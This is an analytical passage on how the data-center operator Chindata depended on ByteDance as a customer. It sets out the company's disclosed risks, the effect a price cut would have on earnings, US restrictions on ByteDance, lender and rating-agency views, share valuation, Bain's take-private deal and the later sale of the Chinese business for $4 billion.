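Chindata warned shareholders in its annual reports that ByteDance might leave, push for lower prices, build its own data centers, fail to pay or come under American restrictions. Listed companies have a legal incentive to mention anything that could go wrong, so the warnings show which risks Chindata recognized but not how likely it thought they were. Those who lent to the company, valued it or bought it had to judge those odds with money at stake.

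### Losing the contracts

If ByteDance let a contract lapse or paid to leave early, Chindata would lose the rent but still owe interest on the money it had borrowed to build. Chindata warned that it might not find new tenants quickly, or at the same fees. Replacing ByteDance would be especially hard because most of the space it leases is in Zhangjiakou and Datong, and few companies lease on that scale.

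Three independent directors considered this risk in August 2023, when they recommended that shareholders accept Bain's offer to take the company private. Chindata's *Schedule 13E-3*, a disclosure that US rules require for such buyouts, lists their reasons, including "dependency on a limited number of major clients" and uncertainty about whether major customers would renew. The directors did not rank these reasons, and they had some motive to stress the company's weaknesses because they were defending a sale.

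Chindata's managers gave the same directors more optimistic forecasts, with revenue rising every year from $849 million in 2023 to $1,889 million in 2028. ByteDance's first contracts expire in 2027, but the managers still forecast revenue growth of 11% that year and 6% the next. They must have expected ByteDance to renew or other customers to replace it.

### A lower price

Even if ByteDance stayed, it could also hurt Chindata by pushing for lower prices. Chindata acknowledged that relying on one large client could give that client "a degree of pricing leverage." Prices are stable during a contract, so ByteDance would have the most leverage when a contract came up for renewal or when it was choosing a data center provider for new space.

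The accounts for 2022 show how much a price cut would matter. ByteDance supplied 86.3% of revenue of 4,552 million yuan, so a 10% cut in everything it paid would have cost:

0.863 × 4,552 million × 0.10 ≈ 393 million yuan

Chindata's costs would have stayed about the same, because the servers would have needed just as much power and cooling. Adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, with some other items the company excludes) would therefore have fallen by the whole 393 million. It was 2,374 million yuan that year, according to ION Analytics' *Bain’s take-private of Chindata set to face dissent from disgruntled minority shareholders* (2023), so it would have fallen by 17%.

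Net profit would have fallen by a larger percentage, because Chindata would still have had to cover interest and depreciation. At China's standard 25% corporate tax rate, it would have fallen by about 295 million yuan, or 45% of the 652 million Chindata earned.

Chindata's stock-market listing may have weakened its position in negotiations with ByteDance. The independent directors noted that public companies must disclose information that can help customers bargain. ByteDance could read about Chindata's profit margins, construction costs and dependence on ByteDance, while Chindata had no comparable accounts from ByteDance.

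Chindata's managers expected adjusted EBITDA to fall from 52.0% of revenue in 2025 to 47.6% in 2026 and then stay near that level. The filing does not give a reason. Lower prices could explain the fall, but so could higher electricity costs or growth in less profitable places. ByteDance's current prices are not public, so it is unclear whether it has negotiated a discount since then.

### Building for itself, or failing to pay

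Chindata warned that some clients might develop or expand their own data centers. ByteDance has since begun to do so, including near Chindata's campus in Datong. Because servers in use are hard to move, ByteDance's own data centers are more likely to slow Chindata's growth than to empty its buildings, at least at first. Slower growth would still be a serious problem, since most of Chindata's growth has come from ByteDance.

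Chindata warned that it could run short of cash and face high legal costs if a tenant in financial trouble paid late or stopped paying. At the end of 2020, customers owed it 422 million yuan, equal to almost a quarter of that year's revenue, after an allowance of about 12 million for bad debts. Chindata then had 6.7 billion yuan in cash, most of it raised from investors to pay for construction, so it could have survived a delay in payment.

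ByteDance has shown little sign of being unable to pay, and banks have been eager to lend to it. A ByteDance default looks like the least likely of the dangers Chindata warned about.

### American action against ByteDance

American restrictions might also have forced Chindata to stop serving ByteDance, even if ByteDance was willing and able to pay. On August 6, 2020, about two months before Chindata listed, President Donald Trump issued an executive order barring anyone under US jurisdiction from certain dealings with ByteDance, which the Commerce Department was to specify. A second order, on August 14, required ByteDance to give up the assets it used to run TikTok in the United States.

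The Commerce Department's rules, published that September, would have stopped app stores from distributing TikTok's American app and other companies from providing some of the services it needed. Other dealings with ByteDance remained legal unless the government decided otherwise. In three rulings between September and December 2020, federal courts blocked the rules before most of them could take effect.

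Chindata said that all its business with ByteDance was in China and served only ByteDance's Chinese operations. But it acknowledged that regulators might still treat it as subject to US jurisdiction, because it was about to trade on Nasdaq and its controlling shareholder was an American private-equity firm. If it then had to cancel large projects, its revenue and profit would fall sharply.

By 2023 Chindata served ByteDance in Malaysia as well as China. In its latest annual filing, the company still warned of canceled projects, AVCJ reported.

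President Joe Biden revoked the August 6 order in June 2021, but in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American app or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A year later, a majority-American joint venture took charge of the app, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

Despite this, ByteDance's payments to Chindata kept growing. Chindata now has Chinese owners and no American listing, so the United States would have much less basis for ordering it to drop a customer. American controls on chip exports could still reduce ByteDance's demand for data center space by limiting the hardware it can buy.

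### How lenders saw the dependence

Lenders had reason to see ByteDance as a strength. They mainly care about receiving interest and getting their money back on time, and a rich tenant on a ten-year contract makes both more likely. The rating agency Fitch took this view in 2021, when it rated Chindata BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. In the passages quoted by the trade publication The Tech Capital, Fitch cited "long-term lease contracts with strong counterparties" as a reason for confidence in Chindata's cash flow, but did not name ByteDance. The weaknesses it mentioned there were Chindata's small size and short history compared with rated data-center companies elsewhere.

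Moody's was more cautious, rating Chindata Ba2 in 2023, which was two steps below Fitch's rating and below investment grade. After Bain agreed to buy out the other shareholders, Moody's said it might lower the rating further. ION Analytics reported that the reasons were higher debt, less transparency and other uncertainties caused by the buyout, and the reported reasons did not include ByteDance.

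Investors priced the risk in February 2023, when Chindata sold $300 million of notes due in 2026. The notes paid 10.5% interest and sold slightly below face value, so they yielded about 10.9% a year. Three-year US Treasury notes yielded a little over 4% at the time. Orders reached nearly $1 billion, according to Bamboo Works' *Chindata Sees Big Demand for $300 Million Note Sale* (2023).

The strong demand shows that many investors found the notes attractive at that yield, but they may still have considered Chindata risky. A company with an investment-grade rating would normally pay much less interest. Dependence on ByteDance does not explain all of the extra interest, because investors also had to consider Chindata's heavy construction spending and the general risk of lending to a private Chinese company. The notes were due before ByteDance's first contracts expired, which protected investors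 from the risk that ByteDance would not renew those contracts.

Two Chinese banks, Shanghai Pudong Development Bank and Industrial Bank, offered a $1.65 billion debt package for the buyout. ION Analytics estimated that the deal would raise Chindata's net debt from 2.8 times its annual EBITDA to more than 5.5 times.

The extra debt would also make a price cut by ByteDance more dangerous. If EBITDA fell 17%, as in the example above, a ratio of 2.8 would rise to about 3.4, and a ratio of 5.5 to about 6.6.

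### Looking for a discount in the share price

If investors feared Chindata's dependence on ByteDance, they should have paid less for its shares than for those of a similar company that relied less on a single customer. The prices below are per American depositary share (ADS).

| Date | Price or offer | US dollars per ADS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2020 | Listing price | 13.50 |
| Late 2020 | Highest closing price | 23.96 |
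| August 2022 | China Merchants Capital's first indication | 13.50 |
| June 6, 2023 | Last close before Bain's bid became public | 6.28 |
| June 2023 | Bain's first offer | 8.00 |
| June 2023 | China Merchants Capital's rival offer | 9.20 |
| August 2023 | Bain's final offer | 8.60 |

Investors showed little concern at the IPO. The prospectus disclosed that ByteDance supplied more than four-fifths of revenue, and Trump had issued his orders against ByteDance only weeks earlier. Even so, AVCJ reported that the shares sold at the top of the proposed price range and rose 20% on their first day.

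By June 2023, Chindata's shares had fallen more than 50% below their listing price and about 74% below their peak. ByteDance's growing share of revenue over that period was probably not the main reason, because investors were selling Chinese data-center shares generally after Beijing's crackdown on the technology industry. Laforga (2023), in *Bain Buying Back Data Centre Operator Chindata with Sweetened $3.2B Deal*, reported that shares in the rival operators GDS and VNET fell by about 90% and 93% between February 2021 and August 2023.

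Chindata also lost its founder and chief executive, Jing Ju, who left abruptly in December 2021. The shares soon fell below $5, and a legal fight with him followed. Meanwhile, US regulators were threatening to delist Chinese companies, including Chindata, if they could not inspect the companies' auditors. That threat eased in December 2022, when inspectors gained access, so it explains less of the low price six months later.

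Citigroup, which advised Chindata's independent directors, calculated in August 2023 that GDS's value, including debt, was 12.3 times its expected adjusted EBITDA for 2023, and VNET's was 5.6 times. Calculated from Citigroup's figures, Chindata's value was about 9 times EBITDA at Bain's final price and about 7 times at the price before the bid.

Chindata traded at a lower multiple than GDS but a higher one than VNET. At GDS's multiple, its ADSs would have been worth about $12.60 each, and at VNET's about $4.50. The comparison covers only two companies, and the gap between them is too wide to estimate reliably how much Chindata's dependence on ByteDance affected its price.

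The gap with GDS suggests that something was holding Chindata back. GDS was losing money and had a lot of debt, while Chindata was profitable and had borrowed less heavily. Dependence on ByteDance is one plausible reason, and Bain's control of the company is another. Bain held about 42% of the shares but 87% of the votes, so it could block any takeover it disliked.

Some informed observers thought the market price was too low. The ten brokers in Citigroup's review had price targets of $9.70 to $14.60. Warren Yang, writing for Bamboo Works, called Chindata undervalued because the American landlords Equinix and Digital Realty traded at much higher multiples of profit and sales. That comparison is poor because Chinese shares carried political risks that American ones did not. Yang named several obstacles to a later resale by Bain, including regulators and the weak finances of likely buyers,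 but did not mention ByteDance.

Possible buyers also privately valued the company above its market price. Chindata disclosed that in August 2022, when its ADSs traded at around $7, an unnamed investor suggested $12.00 per ADS and the state-backed asset manager China Merchants Capital suggested $13.50. These figures are weak evidence because neither party had secured financing. By November the unnamed investor had lowered its figure to below $10.

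Investors may have discounted Chindata's shares for its dependence on ByteDance, but the discount was probably smaller than the fall from $13.50 to $6.28 suggests, because the collapse in the whole sector can explain most of that fall.

### The buyout and the later sale

Bain Capital (2023) presented its $8.60 offer as a good return for public shareholders and a way to secure Chindata's long-term success. The price was 37% above the last close before the bid became public and valued all the shares at about $3.16 billion. It was within the $6.47 to $8.89 range that Citigroup calculated from management's forecasts.

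But open competition did not set this price. China Merchants Capital offered $9.20, and Bain refused to sell to anyone. The directors declined to let China Merchants Capital examine Chindata's books, partly because Bain had enough votes to defeat the rival offer and partly because the financing for that offer was not firm. One shareholder told ION Analytics that Bain's purchase was a "left hand, right hand deal."

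Because Chindata was a Cayman Islands company, shareholders who thought the price too low could also object to the merger and ask a court for the fair value of their shares. ION Analytics expected many funds to do this, but noted that the political risk around ByteDance might deter some. One hedge fund doubted that Chindata would pay if it lost.

A ruling would have given an independent valuation of Chindata that took ByteDance into account, but no Cayman judgment on its shares is known. Decisions in other Chinese buyouts have varied too much to predict the result. According to Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026), in November 2025 the court valued shares in the internet company Sina at more than double the merger price and those in the recruitment company 51job at about half. The 51job shareholders appealed. Cayman Finance reported a third case, in which the court decided that the merger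 price was the best guide to the value of the classifieds company 58.com.

Bain found a buyer for the Chinese business within two years of completing the buyout. Bain Capital (2025) announced a price of $4 billion and called the sale the largest deal in the history of China's data-center industry. Private Equity Wire's *Bain Capital completes $4bn strategic sale of WinTriX’s China Business* reported that when the sale closed in January 2026, Bain described it as evidence of confidence in the long-term growth of Chinese digital infrastructure. Demand for AI computing had grown greatly since 2023, which made large sites with power more valuable.

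The 2025 price was 27% higher than the value of all Chindata's shares in 2023, even though it did not cover the sites in Malaysia and India. Most of the increase seems to have come from having more data centers in China, rather than from buyers becoming less worried about ByteDance. The price per megawatt in service rose only from about $4.9 million to about $5.1 million. This comparison is rough because both figures leave out debt, which may have changed.

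The buyers knew how few customers Chindata had, since HEC Technology had defended that concentration to the Shanghai exchange. HEC hopes to sell more computing to companies like ByteDance, so Chindata's close relationship with ByteDance may have been part of the reason HEC considered the company worth $4 billion.
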